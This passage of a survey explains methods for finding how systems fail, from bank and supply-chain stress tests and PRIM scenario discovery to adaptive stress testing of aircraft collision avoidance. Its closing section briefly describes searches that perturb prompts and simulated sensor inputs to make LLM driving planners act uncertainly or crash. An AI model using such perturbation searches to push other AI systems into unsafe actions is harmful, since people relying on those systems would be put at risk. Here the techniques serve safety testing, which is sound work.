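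These banks, unlike those in DebtRank, cut their lending when they fall short of their capital requirements. The cuts weaken the economy and cause further losses at other banks. Investors also charge weak banks more for funding, which reduces their profits.

The banks' combined core capital ratio started at 15.2 percent at the end of 2022. Aikman and colleagues looked for model runs in which it fell below 10 percent.

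| Time horizon | Share of runs below 10 percent | Typical conditions in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2% | A jump in inflation, a sharp rise in interest rates and falling asset prices |
| 3 years | 2.8% | A deep recession with large falls in asset prices |
| 5 years | 9% | A longer but less deep recession |

Someone who wrote only a recession scenario would miss the danger from inflation in the first year. But Aikman and colleagues warn against reading much into the one-year figure, because such rare runs are hard to interpret. The five-year figure of 9 percent is probably too high, because the model doesn't let banks raise new capital or restructure, which most would try to do over five years.

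They also found that the damage doesn't grow in proportion to the shock. While banks are well capitalised, a moderate slowdown hardly affects them. Below a certain point, a slightly worse economy causes a much larger fall in their capital. Scaling up a mild scenario, as some reverse tests do, can therefore give a wrong estimate of how bad the economy has to get.

Searching for the system's worst outcomes can miss the worst outcomes for an individual bank. Aikman and colleagues compared each bank's capital ratio in the worst tenth of its own runs with its average in the worst tenth for the whole system. The ratio was generally lower in the bank's own worst runs, especially for small banks over long horizons, because a small bank can get into trouble without harming the rest of the system.

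This method's main advantage over finding a single optimum is that it yields a set of failures, each with a rough probability. Aikman and colleagues overstate the method's coverage when they say that enough simulations ensure "that no scenarios are missed", because the runs only recombine past shocks.

### Tracing a shortage back to its source

Supply chains add a complication because a shortage of the final product may begin several stages earlier. In *Reverse Stress Testing for Supply Chain Resilience*, Smith, Gaiewski and colleagues (2025) asked what would most likely cause the United States to lose 5, 20 or 50 percent of its copper wire imports. They used trade records from 2018 to 2024 to model four stages: copper ore, unrefined copper, refined copper and wire.

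At each stage, they divide the loss among suppliers using the formula that gave the fund's most likely scenario, with the covariance matrix of the suppliers' exports and every exposure set to one. If two suppliers' exports vary independently, typically by 2,000 and 1,000 tonnes a month, the first has four times the variance of the second, so the formula assigns it 80 percent of the loss and the second 20 percent. Each supplier's predicted loss then becomes the target for a search among its own suppliers, and so on back to the ore.

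For a 50 percent loss of imports, the results were as follows, in thousands of tonnes.

| Stage | Largest predicted loss | Five largest losses combined |
|---|---|---|
| Copper wire | Canada, 84.6 | 111.3 |
| Refined copper | United States, 7.7 | 12.7 |
| Unrefined copper | Chile, 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Copper ore | Brazil, 0.2 | 0.7 |

With complete data, the total loss would be the same at every stage. Here, almost all of it drops out as the search works back to ore, largely because the records show no copper imports for making Canada's wire. Canada may refine its own copper. The search stops at that wire, so the results for ore account for less than 1 percent of the shortage.

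The ranking of ore producers is also unstable. For a 5 percent loss, the formula ranked Turkey, Spain, Brazil, the United States and Georgia highest. When Smith and colleagues reran it on 1,000 slightly altered covariance matrices, the top five were Canada, the United States, Australia, Taiwan and Papua New Guinea. They trust the second list more, but the lists share only the United States, which makes them a poor basis for deciding which mines to watch. Canada's place at the wire stage is much more secure, though it follows from Canada supplying most American imports of copper wire.

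The method assumes normally distributed changes and relies entirely on past trade data, so it leaves out any kind of blockade or export ban that the records don't contain. It also can't represent a buyer who replaces Canadian wire with wire from a new supplier.

### Choosing which nodes to fail

Grigat and Caccioli could solve their problem reliably because they allowed shocks of any size and losses spread in proportion. The sum of squares then has a single lowest point, so the search can't get stuck at a false one. Many questions about networks don't meet these conditions. For example, a company may want to know which five suppliers would stop its production if they all shut down, and each supplier either shuts down or doesn't.

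The number of ways to choose five nodes out of 100 is

$$\binom{100}{5} = \frac{100 \times 99 \times 98 \times 97 \times 96}{5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 75{,}287{,}520$$

At a thousandth of a second per run, a computer could test them all in about 21 hours. If the model includes chance and each choice needs 1,000 runs, testing would take almost two and a half years. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten nodes out of 100, and running each once would take nearly 550 years.

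Thresholds make the search hard, because two failures may together bring down a firm that would survive either one. In a linear model, the losses from separate shocks add up, so an analyst can test each node once and pick the five worst, however many combinations there are.

A *greedy* search is a shortcut that can miss the most damaging set of nodes. It picks the most damaging node, then the node that adds the most damage to the first, and so on, so choosing five nodes out of 100 takes only 490 runs. Suppose an analyst wants the worst pair. Z's failure brings down three other firms, and W's brings down two different ones. If only X or only Y fails, no other firm does, but if both fail, they bring down a large customer and 20 firms that depend on it. The greedy search picks Z and then W, which cause five further failures, and misses X and Y, which together cause 21.

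Random sampling can find such combinations if there are enough of them. Testing a million of the 75 million groups of five gives about a 74 percent chance of hitting at least one of 100 disastrous groups, but only a 1.3 percent chance if there is just one. An analyst can also start from many random groups and keep swapping one node at a time for a more damaging one. This usually works better than plain sampling, but it can still miss a group like X and Y, where no single swap reveals the danger.

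Many methods for economic scenarios use similar shortcuts. Aikman and colleagues list earlier reverse stress tests that only scaled a few scenarios up and down, searched near large past losses, or checked random points.

An approximate search cannot guarantee that nothing worse exists. If it finds five nodes that bring down the network, the analyst can confirm with one more run of the model that five are enough. But four may also be enough, even if the search finds no such group.

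An analyst can sometimes rule out many groups with a single run. If extra failures never help the survivors, and the network withstands the failure of 20 nodes at once, it also withstands the failure of any five of them, which covers 15,504 groups. The shortcut fails if an early collapse would prompt other firms to protect themselves, because a larger set of failures could then do less damage than a smaller one.

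## Finding the assumptions under which a policy fails

A company that knows which five suppliers could stop its production still has to decide what to do about them, and the best plan may depend on things nobody knows, such as future prices and demand. In robust decision making, which came out of RAND's long-range planning, analysts test a plan under many different assumptions, describe the ones under which it fails, and then change the plan. The second step is called scenario discovery.

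### A loop around a policy

Analysts start by sorting the problem into uncertainties, decision levers, relationships and performance metrics, to use the terms in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* (Eker and Kwakkel, 2018). For an imaginary city planning its water supply for the next 30 years, the uncertainties include rainfall, growth in demand and construction costs. The levers are the things the city could build, such as a reservoir or a recycling plant. The relationships are the model used to calculate water supplies and costs from the uncertainties and levers. The metrics measure whether the city avoids a serious shortage and stays within its budget.

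The analysts then run the reservoir plan through 1,000 combinations of assumptions. They often choose these by *Latin hypercube sampling*, which divides each factor's range into 1,000 equal parts and draws one value from each part, so the sample covers the whole range. Suppose the plan fails in 100 runs, mostly when rainfall drops and demand grows fast. The city adds a recycling plant and runs the same 1,000 combinations again. The plant prevents 70 of the failures but takes the plan over budget in 20 other runs, where construction is expensive. The plan now fails in 50 runs, and the city might prevent the 20 budget failures by building the plant in stages.

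No plan succeeds under all conditions, so the city eventually has to stop revising and choose. This again requires probabilities, but officials only have to judge whether they exceed a threshold. If the plant costs £20 million and prevents a £100 million shortage in the dry, high-demand conditions, it is worth building when those conditions are more than 20 percent likely. Officials who could never agree on the exact probability may well agree that it is above 20 percent. In *Scenarios Emergent!*, Lempert (2017) contrasts this with the usual order of work, in which everybody has to agree on the assumptions before the analysis can recommend anything. He thinks the usual order works well when uncertainty is limited, and recommends the reverse for complex problems with deep uncertainty and many ways to hedge.

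The searches for the most plausible or the smallest shock returned one scenario or a short list. For the city, that scenario might be a 30 percent fall in rainfall combined with doubled demand and very high construction costs. The city couldn't tell from this which of the three mattered, or how bad each would have to get. Scenario discovery instead looks for a simple rule that covers most of the failing runs and few of the successful ones, so it needs both kinds of run.

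Random sampling can miss rare disasters. If a plan fails under only one in 1,000 combinations of assumptions, a random sample of 1,000 combinations has a 37 percent chance of including no failures. An optimiser that moves towards larger losses may find such a failure, so an analyst who is worried about rare failures should use both methods.

### Peeling a box out of the runs

Most analysts look for the rule with the *Patient Rule Induction Method* (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It describes the failures with a *box*, meaning a set of limits on some of the factors, such as "rainfall falls by more than 10 percent and demand grows by more than 2 percent a year". A factor without a limit can take any value. For the city's original plan, the procedure goes like this:

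1. Label each run 1 if the plan failed and 0 if it succeeded. The average label in any group of runs is then the share that failed.
2. Start with a box that contains all 1,000 runs, of which 10 percent failed.
3. For each factor, try cutting off the 5 percent of runs with the highest values, then the 5 percent with the lowest. With three factors, there are six possible cuts.
4. Make the cut that leaves the highest share of failures. If the 50 wettest runs include no failures, cutting them leaves 100 failures in 950 runs, or 10.5 percent.
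5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the box reaches a minimum size, and keep a record of every box along the way.
6. Try adding thin slices back, in case some of the cuts went too far.
7. Choose a box from the record.
8. Drop any limit that makes little difference, and repeat the search on random subsets of the runs to see which limits keep coming back.

The method is called "patient" because each cut removes only a small share of the remaining runs. At 5 percent per cut, going from 1,000 runs to 120 takes about 41 cuts, so one bad cut does little harm. Halving the data each time would take about three cuts, leaving few chances to make up for a bad one.

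Two numbers describe each box:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{failures in the box}}{\text{all failures}} \qquad\qquad \text{density} = \frac{\text{failures in the box}}{\text{all runs in the box}}$$

A cut can never raise coverage, and the algorithm chooses cuts to raise density, so a long series of cuts gains density but loses coverage. The box should also be simple enough to explain, which usually means limiting only a few factors. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, argues that no all-purpose score combines coverage, density and simplicity, so the software should offer many boxes and let the user choose.

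### Wide boxes and tight boxes

The right choice depends on what the user plans to do. Suppose the record for the reservoir plan contains these two boxes, with the tight one inside the wide one.

| | Runs in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density | Failures missed | Successes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide box | 120 | 84 | 84% | 70% | 16 | 36 |
| Tight box | 60 | 54 | 54% | 90% | 46 | 6 |

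The wide box suits a cheap precaution, such as reserving land for a recycling plant, because it misses only 16 failures and acting unnecessarily in 36 runs costs little. The tight box suits a step that is expensive or hard to reverse, such as starting to build the plant as soon as the conditions appear, because the city would rarely build it unnecessarily.

Going from the tight box to the wide one adds 60 runs, and the plan fails in 30 of them. Extending the precaution to those runs is worthwhile if it costs less than half of the loss it prevents. If it costs between 50 and 90 percent of the loss, the city should take it only in the tight box. Above 90 percent, the city shouldn't take it in either box.

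This treats every run as equally likely, which is a strong assumption. As with the runs of the Inland Empire water plan, a density of 70 percent doesn't mean a 70 percent chance of failure. Another weakness is that coverage counts a slight shortage and a catastrophe as one failure each. A box with 84 percent coverage could still miss the worst runs, so it helps to check how large the losses are in the 16 failures outside it.

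### A target for renewable energy

In one of the best-known applications, published in 2010, Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert examined a proposal for the United States to get 25 percent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They asked under what conditions it would become unacceptably expensive. They varied nine factors, which are listed in Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*. For example, the supply of cheap biomass (plant material for fuel) ranged from 450 to 1,000 million tons, and the "backstop" price, which applies when the cheap supply runs out, ranged from $90 to $200 a ton. The policy cost too much in 89 of the 882 runs.

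EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for a free software package, repeats the analysis on the same data. It cuts 10 percent of the runs at a time, and its numbers differ slightly from the original ones because the software scores the cuts differently. These are four of the boxes it produces:

| Box | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density | Factors with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
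| All runs | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% | 0 |
| Chosen box, after dropping one limit | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% | 3 |
| Chosen box, as PRIM found it | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% | 4 |
| End of the peeling | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% | 6 |

The policy is likely to cost too much under three conditions together:

- the supply of cheap biomass is below about 756 million tons;
- the backstop price is at least $150 a ton;
- a 10 percent rise in the price of transport fuel reduces demand by only about 2 to 4 percent.

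This makes economic sense because the country has to buy a lot of expensive biomass, and drivers keep using nearly as much fuel despite the price.

The fourth limit required biofuel to cost at least $73 a unit to produce, in a range that started at $67, so it excluded very little. Dropping it added eight runs, one of which failed, to a box that had 67 failures in 87 runs. A statistical test supports dropping it. Without the limit, 71.6 percent of the runs in the box fail. If the limit made no difference, a box of 87 runs would contain at least 67 failures about 16 percent of the time, too often to rule out chance.

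Resampling can make an unimportant limit look important. When EMA Workbench repeated the search on ten random samples of the data, it found the three main limits every time and the unimportant limit on production cost nine times. Resampling shows whether the algorithm would find a limit again in slightly different data, but an analyst still has to check how much the limit changes the box.

The other 21 failures have no simple explanation. The best second box PRIM found had a density of only 35 percent, so the analyst has to either report these failures without a rule or vary something else in the model.

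All 882 runs tested the same target, so they show where the policy needs changing but not which change would work. One candidate is a clause that relaxes the target when biomass gets too expensive. If the clause kept costs acceptable throughout the three-condition box and changed nothing elsewhere, failures would drop from 89 to 21. To test this, analysts would have to add the clause to the model and rerun all the combinations. They would also have to check how much of the policy's cut in greenhouse gas emissions remained, since a target that is relaxed whenever it becomes expensive may not reduce emissions much.

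### From failures to responses on the Colorado River

A 2012 study of the Colorado River went further towards choosing a response. The Bureau of Reclamation, the US agency that manages much of the river's water, worked on it with the parties to the agreement that divides the river. According to Lempert, the agency's models covered more than 24,000 futures that differed in climate, demand for water and political reactions to a crisis. Groves, Fischbach and colleagues, working for RAND, used robust decision making to find the river system's weaknesses over 50 years and to compare packages of measures.

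Evan Bloom at RAND later grouped the futures by how large a response they would require. Current management was enough in one group, two groups required some adaptation, and the last required a "transformative" response. Lempert plots the groups by the river's average flow over fifty years and its flow in the driest eight-year period. A water manager can track both measures, and both are easier to discuss than 24,000 model runs.

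A second map plots the probability of the mildest group against that of the most severe group. It shows which combinations of the two favour keeping current management and which may call for transformative policies. The map works like the city's 20 percent threshold, but with two probabilities instead of one. People who disagree about the climate can each find their position on the map and see whether their disagreement affects the decision.

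The analysis therefore changed the policy options from one plan for an expected future to several levels of response with conditions attached. It did not settle which the states should adopt. Smith, Zagona and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning*, cite the unexpected length and severity of the basin's drought as evidence that its future is deeply uncertain.

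Analysts often devise candidate policies by hand, but a computer can also search for them. The search usually covers one reference scenario, and the best policies are then tested on other futures. Eker and Kwakkel point out that this can miss a policy that is slightly worse in the reference scenario but much better elsewhere. They keep only the runs in which every outcome is in the worse half of its range, pick a few that differ as much as possible, and search for good policies under each of those scenarios. They then test all the policies on a large set of futures. On a standard test problem, in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake, this produced more robust policies and a wider choice of trade-offs. The lake is hypothetical and very simple, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a real river basin.

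### Trees, rotated boxes and broader searches

The main alternative to PRIM is a *decision tree*. The usual algorithm, CART, finds the factor and cutoff value that best separate failures from successes, splits the runs in two there, and then repeats the process on each part. It runs automatically and assigns every run to a box, but it often produces too many boxes to explain.

EMA Workbench's tutorial also grew a tree on the renewable-energy data, which divided the runs into eight boxes. The two boxes with the most failures held 130 runs between them. Of these runs, 74 were failures (a density of 57 percent), out of 89 failures in the full data (a coverage of 83 percent). Both boxes set limits on the backstop price and on how strongly demand responds to prices, as PRIM's box does. But the tree did not use the supply of cheap biomass, which PRIM selected in every resample. An analyst can be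 more confident about the two conditions that both methods found than about the biomass condition.

PRIM and ordinary trees can only set limits on one factor at a time. Suppose a project has two costs, each anywhere between zero and £1 billion, and it fails if they add up to more than £1.5 billion. The box "both costs are above £0.6 billion" has a coverage of 92 percent and a density of 72 percent. The rule "the sum of the costs is above £1.5 billion" has 100 percent coverage and density. An analyst can find such rules by rotating the data before running PRIM, so that combinations of factors become the new axes. The standard version applies one rotation to all the data, which doesn't help when different parts of the failing region tilt in different directions.

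A tree can instead choose a new tilt at each split. In *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) compared a tree of this kind with PRIM and CART on artificial data, where they knew the true shape of each failing region. They used 10,000 points with two factors, and blurred the edges of the regions to imitate a real model. The two regions were a rectangle tilted by 45 degrees and a barbell.

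| Failing region | Method | Separate boxes or regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Tilted rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Tilted rectangle | Tree with tilted splits | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | Tree with tilted splits | 1 | 88% | 79% |

They concluded that the tilted tree did not outperform PRIM, which remains the algorithm of choice. But the tree did slightly better than the PRIM box on both measures for the rectangle, so the conclusion depends on how hard the tree's rules are to explain. Its single region on the barbell needs four inequalities, each mixing the two factors. The test was also small, with two shapes of two factors each, whereas people use the method on models with dozens of factors. Still, both shapes should have favoured tilted splits,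 and the gain was small, so it seems reasonable to try PRIM first.

PRIM's other weakness is that it optimizes only density. Coverage and simplicity matter only when the analyst picks a box from the record, and the peeling may have missed better ones. In *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, Kwakkel pursues all three aims at once with an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps a population of boxes, combines and alters them, and retains those that no other box beats on every aim. He also tried an improved version of PRIM, which runs PRIM separately on every combination of the important factors and merges the results. The evolutionary search did slightly better but took a lot of computing. The improved PRIM also takes a lot of computing when there are many factors, because nine factors have 511 combinations and twenty have more than a million.

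The extra computing time matters most when analysts work through the results with decision-makers. According to ter Horst and colleagues, an algorithm then has to finish within seconds or tens of seconds. A slightly better box rarely justifies interrupting a meeting, though it could justify running the algorithm overnight beforehand.

A thorough search also has more opportunities to fit chance patterns in the data. Kwakkel gives an example from PRIM, again using the renewable-energy factors. When he resampled to match a box's density, each of the nine factors reappeared at least 80 percent of the time, so resampling couldn't separate the important factors from the rest. He therefore rejects any box, from either method, with a limit that fails the significance test.

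Some policies can fail in several ways, such as costing too much or cutting too little pollution. PRIM only distinguishes failures from everything else, so analysts usually run it once for each kind of failure, and the resulting boxes can overlap. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen built a version that handles several kinds of outcome together and tried it on 286 runs of a model of the world economy. The runs were sorted into five types of future and a remainder. The new version found good rules for some types but none for one, while separate PRIM searches found a rule for each of the five.

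### Whether decision-makers can use the results

Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, tested how people respond to these scenarios in two experiments and a set of interviews. In the experiments, users preferred rotated boxes, which were simpler and more accurate, but mainly when the combined factors were similar in concept. That fits the examples here. A limit on the sum of two costs is easy to understand, but the tilted rule that ter Horst and colleagues give as an example is hard to explain or to check against experience, because it limits 0.6 times economic growth minus 0.4 times the fuel price plus 1.2 times investment risk.

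In the interviews, experts compared scenarios from model runs with scenarios written in the traditional way. They found the written ones easier to understand and more useful for deciding what a study should cover. They thought the ones from model runs contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs and making choices. An organisation could reasonably use both, starting with written scenarios to decide which factors to vary.

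These findings mostly concern what people prefer and consider useful. Preferring a certain kind of box doesn't show that someone understands it, for example that they know a density of 70 percent isn't a probability.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) came closer to measuring decisions. Participants were asked to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, given several goals and much uncertainty, and used a decision tool with either scenarios or forecasts. According to Lempert's summary, only 5 percent of the available strategies held up in the worst cases, and the participants with scenarios chose robust strategies more often and paid more attention to bad outcomes.

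This is the best evidence here that the form of the information changes what people choose, but it is less certain that their choices improve. A robust strategy usually gives up some performance in ordinary conditions, so a fishery that never faces the bad cases would have done better with a less cautious plan. Lempert, who helped develop scenario discovery, co-wrote both studies, so a test by people with no stake in the method would be useful.

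### When the model itself is in doubt

The examples so far vary only the numbers in one model, but people may also disagree about how the system works. Analysts can include this disagreement by adding a switch between versions of the model and treating it as another uncertain factor. In the three-firm cascade, the switch could determine whether creditors wait for repayment or call in loans early.

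Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen describe a model of the European energy system, with 46 uncertain factors, that was run 20,000 times to find the conditions under which the EU's emissions trading scheme performs poorly. The model's switches selected among six paths for economic growth, six trends in electricity use, and two ways physical limits might hold back each of nine technologies. An earlier study had done this to design an adaptive policy, one that changes as events unfold, on top of the scheme.

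Switches cause a problem for the peeling. PRIM can cut only a thin slice from a numerical factor, but from a switch it has to cut a whole version of the model. Suppose a box has 1,000 runs, split about equally among three versions of the model, and one version accounts for only 20 of the 100 failures. Cutting that version leaves 667 runs with 80 failures, a density of 12 percent. Cutting a thin slice of rainfall leaves 950 runs with all 100 failures, a density of 10.5 percent. The simple rule of choosing the highest density cuts the version, and loses a fifth of the failures in one step. A more lenient rule divides the gain by the number of runs it costs:

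$$\frac{\text{density after the cut} - \text{density before the cut}}{\text{number of runs removed}}$$

By this measure, the thin slice gains 0.0105 percentage points for each run removed and the whole version only 0.006, so PRIM cuts the slice. In the European energy case, the lenient rule gave better combinations of coverage and density than the simple one. It made practically no difference in the renewable-energy case, where all nine factors are numerical. The lenient rule is now the default in the most widely used software, according to ter Horst and colleagues.

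The result shows whether the disagreement matters. If the final box doesn't restrict the switch, the policy fails under much the same conditions whichever version is right, and people can leave the disagreement unsettled. If the box includes only one version, the next step is to find out which version is right or to look for a policy that works under both.

Coverage and density need more care here because there is no natural way to decide how many runs each version should get. Suppose a policy fails in 60 percent of the runs of one version and never in the other two. With equal numbers of runs, it fails in 20 percent overall. If the analysts double the runs of the first version, the overall figure rises to 30 percent, although the policy has not changed. Reporting failures separately for each version avoids this problem. A switch between versions also doesn't account for a mechanism that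 every version leaves out.

Scenario discovery is also harder when the model includes randomness. If a combination of assumptions leads to failure 60 percent of the time, a single run may label it a failure or a success by chance. Running every combination 20 times gives a better label but takes 20 times as long, and the analyst still has to decide how often a plan must fail to count as a failure. The blurred edges in the tests by ter Horst and colleagues imitate this randomness, but so far only on simple shapes. Several researchers have tried *logistic regression*, which estimates a chance of failure that rises gradually instead of jumping at the edge of a box. How it compares with PRIM is still unclear.

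Ter Horst and colleagues found only four earlier comparisons of scenario discovery algorithms, most of which used their own test cases, so the results are hard to combine. Researchers have proposed many improvements to the method, but few are widely used. Above all, the field has no agreed measure of how easy a result is to understand. Analysts count the factors with limits or the number of boxes, but they can't use these counts to compare a box with three limits to a tree with three tilted splits.

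Another gap is in handling models that take too long to run thousands of times. In 2009, Bryant listed choosing new runs based on earlier ones as future work for such models. A method from 2020 does this by combining the sampling with the search for rules. Its author tested it on artificial shapes with up to 50 factors, which take almost no time to compute, but a single run of the models that need it can take hours.

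## Searching for failures when agents adapt

Scenario discovery describes a failure by the conditions at the start of a model run, such as low rainfall or expensive biomass. Those conditions may not determine the outcome if the model contains *adaptive agents*, meaning people, firms or AI systems that change their behaviour in response to events or other agents.

The three firms show why. A owes B £5 million and B owes C £5 million, with buffers of £10 million, £4 million and £6 million. Suppose A loses £8 million. It survives, but B hears about the loss and has to decide what to do:

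- If B calls in its loan, A has to raise £5 million quickly. Selling assets at 30 percent below their value costs it another £2.1 million, which takes its total loss above £10 million, and it fails. B and C are safe, but anyone else who has lent to A loses money and may fail too.
- If B waits and A has no further losses, everybody survives. If A loses another £2 million, it fails while still owing B money, B fails as well, and C is left with only £1 million of its buffer.

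The same first shock can therefore lead to zero, one or two failures. Calling in the loan stops the cascade through B but may start another among A's other lenders. The outcome also depends on the sale price, since A would have survived the sale at any discount below about 29 percent.

When agents adapt, a failure is a sequence of events and responses. If ten things can happen at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ sequences, far too many to test.

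### Trying to break a model

*Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models* (Miller, 1998) used an optimiser to try "breaking" a model's conclusions. The optimiser is a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search like the one Kwakkel used to find boxes. It searches over sets of assumptions, giving high scores to those that move the result far from the model's original conclusion.

The usual alternative is to change one assumption at a time, which misses effects that depend on several changing together. Suppose a model multiplies 20 factors together and each could be 10 percent higher. Raising any one raises the result by 10 percent, which looks harmless, but raising all 20 makes the result $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$ times as large. An analyst could guess that worst combination, but in a model with feedback, the damaging direction for one assumption often depends on the others. If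 20 assumptions can each go up or down, there are about a million combinations.

Miller tried the method on World3, a model of global development that Dennis Meadows and his team built for the Club of Rome. According to American Scientist (2012), the model has five main sectors: population, agriculture, industry, resources and pollution. The search found small but powerful nonlinear effects, which Miller thought might indicate weaknesses in the model.

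An optimiser's results don't show whether a failure comes from the real world or from a flaw in the model. If a slight change in assumptions turns growth into collapse, the world economy may really be that sensitive, or the modeller may have written an equation that behaves badly at unusual values. Somebody has to trace the run to find out which.

World3 tracks totals, such as the world's population, and has no individual agents. The same test works on a model with agents if its assumptions include how they react, for example how large a loss makes a lender call in its loans. But a search over fixed assumptions doesn't choose the order of later events.

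### Rewarding likely failures

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) defines its method as a search for the most likely path to a failure in a simulator. The *state* $s_t$ describes everything in the simulator at step $t$, such as each firm's losses and debts. At every step, the search algorithm chooses a *disturbance* $x_t$, a random event in the surroundings such as a gust of wind or a late payment. The simulator then computes the response of the system under test, which gives the next state.

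Likelihood matters because a search can almost always find some way to fail. As Lee and colleagues point out, an oncoming car can swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, and nobody could avoid it. They therefore look for the failing path with the highest probability:

$$\max_{x_0, x_1, \dots} \; \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the last state being a failure}$$

This is the rule for the most likely scenario again, now applied to a whole sequence. To use it, the algorithm needs a *reward*, the score that it tries to maximise:

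$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ measures how close the run came to failing. If the failure is C's collapse, $d$ could be the amount left in C's buffer. Without $d$, a near miss would score no better than a run in which nothing went wrong, and the algorithm would have little to guide its search.

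The logarithms are there because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Take two sequences that both end in failure, where each probability already allows for what has happened before:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sequence | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | −5.3 |
| Second sequence | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0081 | −4.8 |

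The second sequence is more likely, although it contains the rarest single step. An analyst who dismissed every sequence containing a one-in-a-hundred event would discard the more dangerous of the two. Cascades can easily follow this pattern, with one rare shock setting off almost automatic reactions.

The bonus $R_E$ has to be large enough for failures to outscore likely near misses. Suppose a third sequence has three steps with a probability of 0.9 each and ends in a near miss with $d = 1$. Its score is about −1.3, while the second sequence scores $R_E - 4.8$. If $R_E$ is below 3.5, the algorithm will rank the harmless run higher. The reward also doesn't depend on how severe a failure is, so an analyst who cares about severity has to set a harsher threshold.

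Lee and colleagues use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible disturbances. The algorithm returns most often to branches that have scored well, gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried, and finishes each run with random disturbances. An analyst can use it to test a program without access to its internal state, because the algorithm can instead choose the *seeds*, the numbers that start the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds reproduce the same run, so the analyst can replay any failure.

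### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues applied the method to ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS, and gave the researchers prototypes to test. They defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

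The first experiment ran 2,000 simulations of each of 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions drawn from a statistical model of American air traffic. The search found near-collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters. It found them in 25 of 100 encounters with three aircraft, but the two figures aren't comparable because all three aircraft were initially heading for the same point. In a separate test with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found no near-collisions.

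The 18 percent is the success rate of a search that was trying to cause near-collisions. A later version of ACAS X had near-collisions in only 0.017 percent of about six million ordinary simulated encounters based on the same traffic model. In the 82 encounters where the search found no near-collision, nobody knows whether one was impossible or the search missed it.

The sequences themselves are more useful than the count. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the few seconds between an instruction and the pilot's response. In one, a pilot began the instructed climb only after dropping below the other aircraft, so obeying the instruction brought them together. A list of starting positions would not have revealed this, because the failure depended on when the pilot responded.

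Another failure came from the way the aircraft coordinate, exchanging messages in pairs to settle which one climbs and which descends. With three aircraft, one may receive conflicting messages, and it normally stays level while the others go around it. In rare cases all three received conflicting messages, and the system directed them all to hold the same vertical rate, so they kept converging without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, which is some evidence that the search finds real weaknesses.

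Lee and colleagues also compared the two systems by running both with the same seeds and rewarding the algorithm when one failed and the other didn't. They searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each.

| Comparison | Near-collisions found | Encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 39 | 22 |

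The second column of figures is probably the better guide, because paths from the same starting position may be variations on one failure. Both columns favour the new system, ACAS X, as did ordinary simulations, in which it reduced the chance of a near-collision by 17 to 54 percent. The search also showed that ACAS X was worse in some cases where an aircraft was climbing or descending fast. It waits longer before giving an instruction, which avoids unnecessary alerts but sometimes leaves too little time in these cases. Its designers have to decide whether preventing these rare failures is worth more alerts in ordinary flights.

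"Most likely" here means the most likely failure the algorithm found. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, found likelier failures than tree search and found them more efficiently. A poor search can therefore miss likelier failures and make a system look safer than it is.

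### Searches on AI agents

Researchers have since applied these methods to AI agents. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (2025) used adaptive stress testing and tree search on language models that plan driving manoeuvres among other vehicles. The search changed what the model was told, including by simulating sensor faults and rewording the prompt, to find combinations that made the model act with high uncertainty or crash the vehicle. High uncertainty is easier to find than a crash, but it is only a warning sign, since an uncertain planner may still choose a safe action.

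*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm that changes conditions such as the agents' starting positions to minimize the team's total reward. It defines a *coordination failure* as one caused by incompatible choices, even though each agent does what looks best by its own estimates. The three aircraft with conflicting messages would fit this description. A low team reward can also come from one agent performing badly, so it isn't enough to identify a coordination failure. The difference matters because retraining the weakest agent won't help if the fault lies in the rules for coordinating.

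Complex agents can take a long time to run, so *DreamTest* (2026) uses a *surrogate*, a fast model that predicts whether a trained agent will fail in a given situation. The search can then concentrate on the situations where failure seems most likely. On three benchmarks, the best versions of *DreamTest* found more new failures on average than the alternatives.

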